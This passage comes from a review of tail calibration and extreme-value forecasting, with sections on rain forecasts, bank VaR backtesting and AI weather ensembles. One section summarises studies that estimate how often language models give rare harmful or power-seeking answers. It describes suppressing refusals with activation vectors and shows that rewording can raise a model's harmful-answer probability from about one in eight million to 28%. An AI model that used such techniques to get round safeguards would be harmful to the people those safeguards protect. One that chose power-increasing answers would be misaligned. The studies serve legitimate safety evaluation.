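If a forecast gives a 2% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 0.5% chance of more than 15 mm, and 15 mm falls, the excess PIT for a 10 mm threshold is (0.995 − 0.98)/0.02 = 0.75. This means that 75% of the probability the forecast placed above 10 mm was for amounts up to 15 mm. Values that cluster near 1 show that extremes were larger than forecast, so the forecast's tail was too light. A forecaster is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio tends to 1 and the distribution of the excess PIT tends to uniform as the threshold t rises towards the largest possible outcome.

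Each condition can hold without the other. A forecaster who halves every true probability above some level still gets the severity right, because the factor of one half cancels in the excess PIT. But exceedances then occur twice as often as forecast.

A "misinformed" forecaster has the opposite problem. Each day's outcome follows an exponential distribution whose rate is drawn from a gamma distribution. The forecaster also issues an exponential distribution but draws its rate independently from the same gamma distribution. Averaged over all days, the forecast probabilities are right and the occurrence ratio is 1 at every threshold. But extreme outcomes come mostly from days with an unusually low rate, when excesses are large, and the forecaster cannot tell which days those are.

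If the rates have mean 1 and variance 1/4, the outcome exceeds 20 about once in 1,300 days, and by 8 on average. The forecasts for those days imply an average excess of only 1.3. As the threshold rises, the excess PIT values all move towards 1.

### Tail calibration of European rain forecasts

Allen and colleagues applied these checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead precipitation forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They compared the 51-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with a smoothed version and two statistically corrected versions, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97%, 99% and 99.5% quantiles.

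The raw ensemble was biased and too narrow, and its tail calibration worsened as the threshold rose. Both corrections gave much better calibration overall, but the logistic version's tail was still far too light. Its average CRPS was nevertheless about 1% better than that of the extreme value version, so a forecaster choosing by CRPS, the usual score, would have picked the version that was worse for heavy rain.

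The extreme value version did best in the tail, and Allen and colleagues call it tail calibrated. Their own tests support a weaker conclusion.

| Threshold | p-value for occurrence | p-value for severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At every threshold, one of the two p-values is below 0.05. When Allen and colleagues instead set a separate high threshold for each station, they found that the corrected forecasts' tails were too light. But the tests assume that forecasts are independent, and a single storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so the p-values make the evidence against the forecasts look stronger than it is. The extreme value version is clearly better than the alternatives, but these data do not establish that it is tail calibrated.

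Researchers have since applied the same diagnostics to AI weather ensembles, as in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026).

### Thresholds, small samples and the limit

The definition of tail calibration involves a limit, but any check has to use a finite threshold, and the theory gives no rule for choosing it. The trade-off is the same as when fitting a Pareto tail, and the choice can change the result. The rain forecasts failed the severity check at 5 mm, with about 2,400 exceedances, but passed at 15 mm, with about 400. The forecasts may be better for heavier rain, or the smaller sample may have hidden the fault.

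With 20 exceedances, a ten-bin histogram of excess PIT values averages only two per bin. Under a bound that Shahroudi and Kull use, the observed cumulative curve can differ from the true one by up to 30 percentage points at 95% confidence with 20 independent exceedances, and by up to 7 points with 400. At a threshold that one outcome in 1,000 exceeds, collecting 400 exceedances takes about 400,000 forecasts.

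Correcting the tail is also risky when samples are small. On eight standard datasets, with a threshold at the 90% quantile, Shahroudi and Kull's method reduced the average calibration error above the threshold from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. But in simulations with very few observations above the threshold, the correction could make calibration worse unless they shrank it towards no change.

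Pooling cases can hide errors in the tail, as it can in an ordinary PIT histogram. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who randomly gives each extreme either half or one and a half times its true probability. The occurrence ratio is still 1 and the excess PIT is still uniform, so the forecaster passes both checks even though every one of these probabilities is wrong. Grouping the cases by forecast probability would expose the error, but would leave fewer cases in each group.

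Tail calibration is defined in the limit of high thresholds, but data can only test it at finite ones, so Brehmer and Strokorb's mixture is a problem here too. Suppose the truth is Gaussian and a forecaster issues that Gaussian with 1% Student-t mixed in. For outcomes more than 3.29σ from the centre, the occurrence ratio is 0.91, and the shortfall reaches twice its standard error only after nearly half a million forecasts. Beyond 5σ the ratio is below 0.02, but a Gaussian outcome that far out occurs only about once in 1.7 million forecasts. This forecaster correctly fails the definition of tail calibration, but a check on any realistic amount of data would probably miss the failure.

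Shahroudi and Kull avoid the limit by testing forecasts at a threshold chosen in advance because it matters to a decision, such as the level at which demand exceeds capacity. Users can check the forecasts at that threshold as long as outcomes sometimes pass it. This does not check forecasts at higher levels, where an estimate still depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

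## Controlled experiments: Gaussian models against tail models

Researchers can get enough cases to check a tail forecast by sending a language model 100,000 queries or drawing millions of samples from a known distribution. They can then compare the results with a forecast based on a small part of the data.

### Forecasting a language model's rarest responses

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before release, and users then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast from a small test how bad the worst query in a much larger set would be. They measured each query's probability of producing an unwanted response, rather than just recording whether it produced one. A model's answers vary at random, so a query that it refuses once might still produce an unwanted response on one try in a million.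 The probabilities show how close the worst queries came to doing so. If the test recorded only a thousand refusals, the rule of three would give just an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of unwanted responses.

They converted each probability p to a score:

score = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so any extrapolated score converts back to a probability below 1. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37.

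Jones and colleagues assumed that the highest scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 in extreme value theory. Under this assumption, the score that one query in n exceeds rises linearly with log n. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores by least squares and extended it to larger n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. These are roughly the levels that one query in 1,000 and one in 100 exceed. A line through the two points rises by 0.41 for each tenfold increase in n, which divides the exponent by 1.5. The forecast is therefore that one query in 10,000 exceeds 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 exceeds 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. The forecast depends heavily on the few queries with the highest probabilities. If the highest had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast level for one query in 100,000 would be 0.3%.

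The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, using their mean and standard deviation, and calculated the expected maximum of n draws from it.

The main experiment covered 19 kinds of dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues tested four models, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. For the second row of the table, they used a key word in that sentence because full sentences rarely had a high probability. Errors are average absolute differences in base-10 logarithms, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

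| Quantity forecast | Error, line through the ten highest scores | Error, normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among up to 90,000 queries | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
| Share of queries above a high threshold | 0.8 (a factor of 6) | 3.7 (a factor of 5,000) |
| Chance of at least one unwanted response | 1.3 (a factor of 20) | 2.5 (a factor of 300) |

The normal fit underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the tail fit tended to overestimate, which is the more cautious error. The tail fit's forecasts were within a factor of ten only 72% of the time, so a developer could not rely on any single one. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have an average error of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude,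 a factor of 2,500.

The tail fit also improved more with extra data. For 10,000 queries, its error fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000. The normal fit's error was slightly lower with 100 test queries, at 2.10, but fell only to 2.03 with 1,000. For the share of queries above a threshold, the normal fit's error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 as the tests got larger, although the cases left to forecast were also rarer.

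The two methods differ in the data they use as well as the curve they fit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Gaussian shape. A Gaussian tail also has ξ = 0 in the limit, and a normal curve fitted only to the highest scores might have done much better. The experiment is stronger evidence for fitting the tail separately than for using a straight line. Jones and colleagues justify the line partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and leave tests of other tail shapes to later work.

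The advantage was smaller in an experiment on multiple-choice questions, where unwanted responses included answers that increased the model's own power. On average, the tail fit missed the highest probability by 5 percentage points and the normal fit missed it by 12. Where no test case had exceeded 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average errors were 14 and 18 points. When Jones and colleagues combined the probabilities for ten questions at a time, the two methods performed about equally well.

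### Importance sampling of rare responses

Measuring the probability of any harmful answer, however worded, requires sampling many answers to the same query. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers will contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing answers from an altered model that gives harmful ones more often, then correcting for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts as

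weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model,

and harmless answers count as zero. The average over all samples estimates the original model's probability of a harmful answer.

Suppose there are only two harmful answers. The original model gives the first with probability 0.00009 and the second with probability 0.00001, while the altered model gives them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.0003 and 0.0001. In 500 samples from the altered model, the first should appear about 150 times and the second about 50 times. With those counts, the estimate is (150 × 0.0003 + 50 × 0.0001)/500 = 0.0001, which is correct, with a standard error of about 6%. Ordinary sampling would need nearly three million answers for the same precision.

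The method can fail undetected if the altered model gives some kind of harmful answer much less often than the original model does. Suppose a third harmful answer has probability 0.0001 under the original model but only 0.00001 under the altered one. The true total is now 0.0002, but 199 out of 200 runs of 500 samples each will not contain the third answer, and their estimates will be about half the true value. In the remaining run, the third answer's weight of 10 will raise the estimate to about 2%. The estimates are right on average, but their errors have a very long tail.

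In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five small open models. They made each model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. To keep the importance weights from varying too widely, they could mix the altered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few words.

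Many queries had a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the probabilities from such large samples with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

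The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a benchmark of 10,000 samples will contain none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the benchmark found no harmful answers, so their comparison does not test the method where ordinary sampling fails. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far below anything the benchmark could confirm. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the true probability falls. Wrongly flagging one harmless answer in 10,000 would double an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

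### Turning Gaussian noise into heavy tails

The Gaussian assumption can also enter a forecast through a generative model, since many of these models turn Gaussian noise into simulated outcomes. A normalizing flow does this with a trained, invertible function. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the function's slope is bounded, Gaussian noise cannot produce heavy-tailed outcomes.

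In one dimension, if the slope of T never exceeds M, then T(z) is at most T(0) + Mz for positive z. An outcome can exceed x only if z exceeds (x − T(0))/M, so the outcome's tail is no heavier than that of a Gaussian with standard deviation M.

A function that turns noise into a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and variance 1 must get steeper as the noise value grows. It has to map 4 to about 19, 5 to about 90, and 6 to about 600.

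The theorem concerns the limit, however, so a bounded slope can be enough in practice. A function with a maximum slope of 160 could reproduce this Student-t distribution exactly for noise values between -5 and 5, which covers all but 6 samples in 10 million. If a flow gets the 99.9% interval wrong, the cause is more likely its design or a shortage of extreme training data than the theorem alone.

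Jaini and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known tail. They drew 10,000 samples from a two-dimensional Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom and trained flows on half of them. They estimated a tail coefficient, which equals the shape parameter ξ when the tail is heavy. It was 0.81 for the true distribution but only 0.15 for the output of a standard flow, the same as for its Gaussian input. The theoretical values are 0.5 for the Student-t distribution and 0 for the Gaussian, so the estimates were too high, but the flow had clearly not made the tail heavier. When they replaced the Gaussian input with a Student-t distribution whose degrees of freedom the model could learn, the coefficient rose to 0.80.

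The change made little difference to the overall score on five standard datasets, which is unsurprising because average scores depend little on the tail. A single Student-t input is also limited when variables have different tails. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) proves that if the input has the same tail in every direction, and both the function and its inverse have bounded slopes, the output also has the same tail in every direction. The other remedy is a steeper function, which *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) investigates. Jaini and colleagues had found that functions with exponential slopes made training unstable.

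### Heavy-tailed noise in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which some AI weather ensembles use, also start from noise but remove it in many small steps. To train one, researchers add known amounts of noise to real data and teach a neural network to recover the original. Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, replaced the Gaussian noise with Student-t noise and tested the result on a US weather archive, forecasting two variables one hour ahead. In the table, tail mismatch is the largest gap between the forecast and observed cumulative distributions in the tails, so 0 means a perfect match.

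| Variable | Noise | Tail mismatch | CRPS | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water in the air column | Gaussian | 0.715 | 1.696 | 4.473 |
| | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.419 | 1.649 | 4.526 |
| | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.665 | 1.609 | 4.361 |
| Vertical wind | Gaussian | 0.345 | 0.304 | 0.664 |
| | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.111 | 0.295 | 0.734 |
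| | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.323 | 0.301 | 0.674 |

With three degrees of freedom, the tail mismatch fell by 41% for water and 68% for wind, but the root-mean-square error rose by 1% for water and 11% for wind. With five degrees of freedom, most of the improvement in the tail disappeared. For water, as for the European rain forecasts, the version that modelled the tail best did not have the best CRPS.

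Newer results are less favourable to heavy-tailed noise. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) compared Gaussian models with Pandey and colleagues' design and with one that uses stable distributions, and found no consistent benefit from heavy-tailed noise. Stable distributions keep their shape when independent values are added, and all except the Gaussian are heavy-tailed. On simulated heavy-tailed data with 150 variables and 25,000 training samples, the Gaussian models were competitive up to the 99% quantile and did better at more extreme levels such as 99.99%.

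They also ran the heavy-tailed models with every network weight set to zero. On the simulated data, the Student-t model's tail was almost the same with and without training, so it came mostly from the noise and the sampling procedure. A model can therefore score well on the tail after learning very little. But on the wildfire data, which has a single variable, the size of US wildfires, training clearly improved the tails of both heavy-tailed models.

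The amount of data seems to affect which type of noise works better. In a further test on simulated data, Gaussian noise gave the better overall fit with up to 1,000 training samples. With 10,000, stable noise did better for 5 and 30 variables, but Gaussian noise still did better for 50. Cherkaoui and colleagues also could not reproduce the ranking in the paper that introduced the stable-noise design, even with that paper's code.

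They suggest that small errors accumulate over the many denoising steps. If each of 128 steps misplaced 0.1% of the probability, the total could reach 12%. But their proof applies to any chain of steps, including one with Gaussian noise, so it does not explain why heavy-tailed noise should be harder to learn from.

Their theory is also of little use for rare events. They bound the largest error in the probability of any event, drawing on *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026), which studies how accurately standard Gaussian diffusion can learn heavy-tailed data. Like the Berry–Esseen bound, theirs limits only the absolute error, so it is too coarse for small probabilities.

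The experiments do not settle the dispute with Pandey and colleagues. The main comparisons used one training run per model, although results from the stable-noise design can vary a lot between runs. Cherkaoui and colleagues also tuned the noise scale of most Gaussian models but fixed the Student-t noise at 2.2 degrees of freedom, even though Pandey and colleagues had found that this setting strongly affects the tail. Heavy-tailed noise can help when there is enough data and the noise is tuned to the variable, but it does not reliably replace checking the tail.

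### Test and deployment cases from the same source

In all the language-model forecasts, Jones and colleagues used the same instructions to generate the test queries and the "deployment" queries. They did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, though real users may adapt their queries to a model's weaknesses.

Small changes in wording can affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

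They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore covered new wordings of familiar requests, not new kinds of request. Cherkaoui and colleagues introduced a similar weakness when they assigned individual hours of rainfall data to training or evaluation at random, because hours from the same storm could fall in both.

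In the earlier example, the forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries was 1.7%. If one deployment query in 10,000 were of a kind absent from the test and had a 28% chance of success, the probability for the worst query would almost certainly be at least 28%. Testing more queries from the original source would not reveal the problem. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage and updating the forecast during deployment. This would help with gradual changes but not with attack methods that nobody has tried yet.

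## Bank loss forecasts compared with daily trading results

A bank has to forecast tomorrow's market, which may be unlike anything in its records, whereas an experimenter can draw test cases from the same source as the data behind a forecast. Since the late 1990s, regulators have required large banks to compare their daily loss forecasts with their trading results, so these comparisons cover several crises as well as years of calm.

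### How a bank sets its daily limit

The usual forecast is a one-day VaR at the 1% level. To calculate it by historical simulation, the bank applies the price movements of each past day in a window to its current positions and ranks the resulting gains and losses. With 750 past days, about three years, the VaR falls near the eighth-worst result. Alternatively, the bank can fit a distribution to the movements of interest rates, share prices and other market factors, and simulate many possible days from it. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O’Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks. Three used standard historical simulation, one gave recent volatility more influence, and one fitted a distribution.

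Historical simulation does not assume a Gaussian shape, but it adjusts slowly when volatility changes. If results are Gaussian and their standard deviation suddenly doubles, losses exceed the old limit on 12% of days. Six months later, a limit based on three years of data has risen by only 36%, and losses still exceed it on 5.6% of days.

These records are among the best long-running tests of tail forecasts used in practice. The bank sets a loss limit at a fixed probability before each outcome and learns the result the next day. But the test covers only one quantile, and different banks' results depend on many of the same markets. In the older data, trading results also include fees and commissions, which the limits exclude. This income is usually positive, so exceedances are rarer than they would otherwise be.

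### Six banks in 1998

*How Accurate Are Value‐at‐Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) provided the first direct evidence on the accuracy of banks' loss forecasts. It used six large US banks' records up to March 2000, most of which began in January 1998. Losses should have exceeded the banks' 3,640 daily forecasts about 36 times, but did so only 16 times. Fourteen of those came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. Losses exceeded 3.6% of the forecasts in those three months and 0.06% the rest of the time.

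The study also fitted a GARCH model, which updates its variance after each day's result, to each bank's total profit and loss. The model assumed normal errors and used no information about the bank's positions. Losses exceeded its limits on 1.2% of days (43 exceedances), although the limits were lower on average than the banks' own at five of the six banks. At four of the five banks that had exceedances, the GARCH limits rose by 80% to 250% in the crisis months, while the banks' own limits changed by between −20% and +30%. Even so, losses exceeded the GARCH limits on 5.2% of days in those months.

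Berkowitz and O'Brien offer several reasons why the banks' limits were usually too wide. Besides ignoring fee income, some banks calculated a limit for each line of business and added them together, as if every line would have its worst day at once. For two independent Gaussian businesses of equal size, this makes the total 41% too high. Regulators also penalised banks for too many exceedances but not for too few.

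### Five banks before and during the financial crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen's data run from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007. Over the whole period, four of the five banks had an exceedance rate statistically consistent with 1%. But the banks had almost no exceedances before the crisis and far too many during it, and these opposite errors offset each other in the average.

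The table compares the banks' own limits with those from models that O'Brien and Szerszen fitted to two years of each bank's past results. The figures are simple averages of the banks' exceedance rates, which should be 1%. The second column covers the four banks with enough data before the crisis. The last column separates two banks that suffered extreme losses and whose limits adjusted especially slowly.

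| Source of the 1% limit | Before June 2007 | Crisis, three banks | Crisis, two banks with extreme losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own model | 0.1% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Historical simulation | 1.4% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| GARCH, normal errors | 0.9% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| GARCH, Student-t errors | 0.5% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| GARCH, Pareto tail | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| GARCH, past errors rescaled | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.3% |

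The worst of the five banks exceeded its own limit on 10% of days during the crisis. At the four banks with data for both periods, the standard deviation of daily results rose by a factor of 3 to 16, while the average limit only about doubled.

The banks' limits also moved too slowly to follow the changes within the crisis. Movements lasting less than three months accounted for 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of daily results, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in the limits. Exceedances clustered significantly at three of the five banks. They clustered at all five with historical simulation and at only one with the normal GARCH model.

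The banks' models had one advantage, their use of current positions. At two banks, the models' limits predicted which days would bring large gains or losses better than the GARCH limits did. O'Brien and Szerszen therefore suggest combining the two methods by calculating what the current portfolio would have earned on past days and fitting a GARCH model to that series.

### How much was width and how much was shape

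At the 1% level, most of the measurable failure came from forecasts that were too narrow. If errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a forecaster uses a Gaussian with the correct variance, losses pass the 1% limit on only 1.4% of days. If errors are Gaussian, the limit has to be 29% too low for losses to pass it on 5.0% of days, the average for the five banks.

The fitted models support this. During the crisis, the average exceedance rate across all five banks was 4.5% for historical simulation and 3.1% for the GARCH model with normal errors. Following recent volatility thus removed about 40% of the excess over 1%. Replacing the normal errors with a Pareto tail lowered the average only to 3.0%.

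That change is small because results improved at some banks and worsened at others. Heavier-tailed GARCH models reduced the exceedance rate from 3.2% to between 2.2% and 2.5% at the three banks without extreme losses, but increased it at the other two. The Student-t model treated the extreme losses as rare draws from a heavy tail, so it raised its volatility estimate less afterwards and set its limits too low for the volatile days that followed.

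About 60% of the excess remained whichever of the better models was used. Some of it arose because a GARCH limit is still too low when the first large loss occurs. All five banks' GARCH volatility forecasts then tended to be too high after large shocks. At the two banks with extreme losses, the forecasts had almost no ability to predict the size of the next day's result.

The shape of the distribution matters much more for the size of the losses. At each of the two banks with extreme losses, the worst daily loss exceeded the bank's limit by more than 25 standard deviations of its results over the whole record. At one of them, this excess was about 38 times the average limit during the crisis.

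A later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O’Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), added the years after the crisis, when the banks' limits were again too wide.

### The capital multiplier

The main US capital requirement for trading risk starts with two ten-day loss limits, one for current conditions and one for a past period of stress. The bank adds them together and multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how many exceedances, which regulators call exceptions, it had over the last 250 trading days. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the factor is 3 for up to four exceptions, 3.4 for five and 3.5 for six, and rises further to 4 for ten or more.

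The increases match what a Gaussian error model would require. Five exceptions in 250 days are a rate of 2%. A Gaussian loss exceeds 2.05σ on 2% of days and 2.33σ on 1%, so the limit has to rise by 13% to bring the rate down to 1%, which takes the factor from 3 to 3.4. For ten exceptions, a rate of 4%, the same calculation gives a 33% increase and a factor of 4. The penalty therefore corrects the width of the forecast distribution by at most 33%, and assumes that its shape is Gaussian. Under the same assumption, the bank that exceeded its limit on 10% of days in the financial crisis would have needed an increase of 81%.

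The starting factor of 3 provides more protection against assuming the wrong distribution shape. By Chebyshev's inequality, if results are symmetric around zero with a finite variance, the chance of a loss beyond 7.1σ is at most 1%. Since 7.1σ is about three times the Gaussian limit, the factor covers any such distribution if the bank estimates σ correctly, but the banks' estimates were badly wrong in 2007 and 2008.

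### March 2020

Between January and March 2020, nine of the largest US banks had 57 exceptions, an average of 6.3 each. A correct limit would have produced about 0.6 per bank in the quarter's 62 trading days. The exceptions came as markets crashed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and most involved losses on credit, interest rates or both.

Abboud and colleagues, all at the Federal Reserve, examined whether bad models were the cause. They applied several standard methods to a simple portfolio split equally among US shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds.

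| Method | Exceptions, January to March 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters fixed at their 2019 values | 9 |
| GARCH, 2019 parameters and data a week old | 11 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week old | 9 |

The banks had done about as well as the best benchmark, even though their portfolios were much more complicated. Abboud and colleagues concluded that the main cause was extraordinary markets rather than serious faults in the models. They acknowledged that the banks' habit of setting wide limits may have kept the number of exceptions down.

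Regulators took a similar view. They first stopped banks' multipliers from rising and later excluded every exception from 6 to 27 March. Without the initial relief, capital requirements for trading risk would have risen by about $3.3 billion. Regulators feared that higher requirements would make banks lend and trade less just as the economy was contracting.

That is a reasonable argument about capital, but it does not show that the forecasts were sound. A loss limit is meant to warn of extreme markets, and a forecaster who leaves those markets out of the record can no longer test whether it does. The benchmark comparison does not show that the banks' models were adequate either, because the best GARCH model also failed. If a limit has a true exceedance rate of 1% and its exceedances are independent, the chance of six or more in 62 days is about 1 in 26,000. The comparison shows only that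 a standard alternative would have done no better.

The exceptions were also partly predictable. *Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) used data from individual trading desks and found that exceptions in the previous ten business days helped to forecast new ones, more so during the crisis than in 2019. The level of the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, also helped. Neither would have helped if the limits had fully reflected this information. A sudden crash is therefore a better excuse for the first exception than for later ones.

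One comparison also exaggerates how exceptional markets were in early 2020. It sets the VIX's largest one-day rise in that period, 24.9 points, against the 99th percentile of daily changes during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, 7.0 points, which the VIX would have exceeded on seven or eight days in those three years. The comparison with official stress tests is more persuasive. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by 1.34 percentage points from its highest to its lowest level in the quarter, more than twice the fall in the Federal Reserve's severe scenario.

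The banks made money overall despite the exceptions. The test assumes that a bank keeps the previous evening's portfolio unchanged, but clients traded heavily in March 2020, and the banks earned more on new positions than they lost on old ones. Such profits may not be available in another crisis, since in 2008 trading dried up and banks suffered large losses.

### Exceptions in 2025 and 2026

US banks have had further bursts of exceptions since 2020. The trade publication Risk.net counts exceptions each quarter at about three dozen banks (34 at the end of 2024). If their 1% limits were correct, 34 banks would together have about 21 exceptions a quarter.

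According to *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, the number of exceptions never exceeded seven in a quarter from April 2020 to September 2021, then ranged from 10 to 30 a quarter until early 2023. There were 34 exceptions in the second quarter of 2025, when US tariff announcements disrupted markets. *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* reports that this was the highest quarterly total since the first quarter of 2020, when there were 207. The 2025 figure was about 1.6 times the number expected from correct limits, and the 2020 figure was around ten times that number. The quiet quarters had far fewer exceptions than expected, so limits seem to have remained too wide in calm markets.

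JPMorgan's exceptions in the second quarter of 2025 brought its total to six in nine months, according to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*. Its multiplier rose to 3.5. Bankers told Global Trading, in *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, that more exceptions were a fact of life in such volatile markets. This was much the same defence as in 2020, but this time the penalty applied.

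Six exceptions are not strong evidence against JPMorgan's model. A correct limit would produce at least six in nine months about 1.2% of the time, but if 34 banks had correct limits and independent results, the chance that at least one would have such a run is roughly one in three.

*Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4* reports that markets were calmer at the end of 2025 and only three US banks had an exception in the fourth quarter. The first quarter of 2026 was worse, with Goldman Sachs recording three exceptions and its multiplier rising above 3 for the first time in more than a decade, according to Walker (2026) in *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. Buttle (2026), in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*, reports that exceptions at US banks then more than doubled in the third quarter, when Goldman Sachs and Bank of America both received higher multipliers.

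### From VaR to expected shortfall

New international rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, replace VaR with expected shortfall in banks' capital calculations. Expected shortfall is the average loss on days when the loss passes the limit, so it depends on the size of those losses. For a Gaussian, the 1% limit is 2.33σ and the average loss beyond it is 2.67σ. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, the figures are 2.62σ and 4.04σ. The heavier tail raises the limit by 13% and the expected shortfall by 52%.

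The same sensitivity makes expected shortfall hard to estimate. O'Brien and Szerszen forecast it with a GARCH model and a Pareto tail. Depending on the bank, the average loss beyond the model's limit was 1% to 19% larger than forecast before the financial crisis and 20% to 83% larger during it. The forecasts also depended heavily on the model. For one bank with extreme losses, the average forecast in the crisis ranged from 3.0 standard deviations of its results with Student-t errors to 10.0 with rescaled past errors.

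Under the new rules, banks estimate expected shortfall only for stressed conditions, so their capital requirements should rise less when markets become volatile. Supervisors will still judge the models by counting VaR exceptions, with a multiplier that rises from 1.5 to 2, again an increase of at most one third. A bank can pass this test even if it badly underestimates the average loss beyond its VaR.

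The change has been slow. In March 2026, the US rules for the remaining Basel III standards, which include the trading review, were still only a proposal, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that some banks already subject to the new trading rules, including Bank of Montreal and UBS, have chosen to calculate capital with the regulators' standardised formula instead of their own models. If many others do the same, researchers may have fewer regulatory loss forecasts to compare with outcomes in the next crisis.

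## Weather forecasts compared with record-breaking events

A global weather model covers hundreds of thousands of places at once, so its forecasts meet far more extreme outcomes in a year than a bank's daily forecasts do. In a stable climate, a place with 39 years of data would have a 1-in-40 chance of breaking a given month's heat record in the next year. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used a grid with 244,450 land cells. Each cell has 12 monthly heat records, so up to about 73,000 would be broken in a typical year even without global warming. Checking each cell twice a day, they found 162,751 cases of record heat in 2020, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. These cases are far from independent, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days.

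### Physics-based and AI ensembles

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves the equations of motion forward in time. Small errors in the starting state grow, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts, called members, from slightly different starting states. The forecast probability of breaking a record is the share of members that exceed it, so the smallest probability above zero is 2%, or one member in 50. This method assumes no particular shape for the forecast distribution, but the members can still be too similar to one another.

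AI weather models learn instead from decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the atmosphere from historical observations. Early ones such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi give a single value for each place and time. Newer ones produce ensembles of forecasts. GenCast, a diffusion model, starts each member from different random noise. WeatherNext 2 makes random changes to the network itself and combines several separately trained networks. U-Cast also combines networks and randomly switches off parts of them. ArchesWeatherGen makes one average forecast and then generates random departures from it.

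### Single-valued AI forecasts of records

Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. The AI models mostly had smaller errors over all cases in 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models also forecast too few records and underestimated records by an amount that grew almost in proportion to how far the event exceeded the old record.

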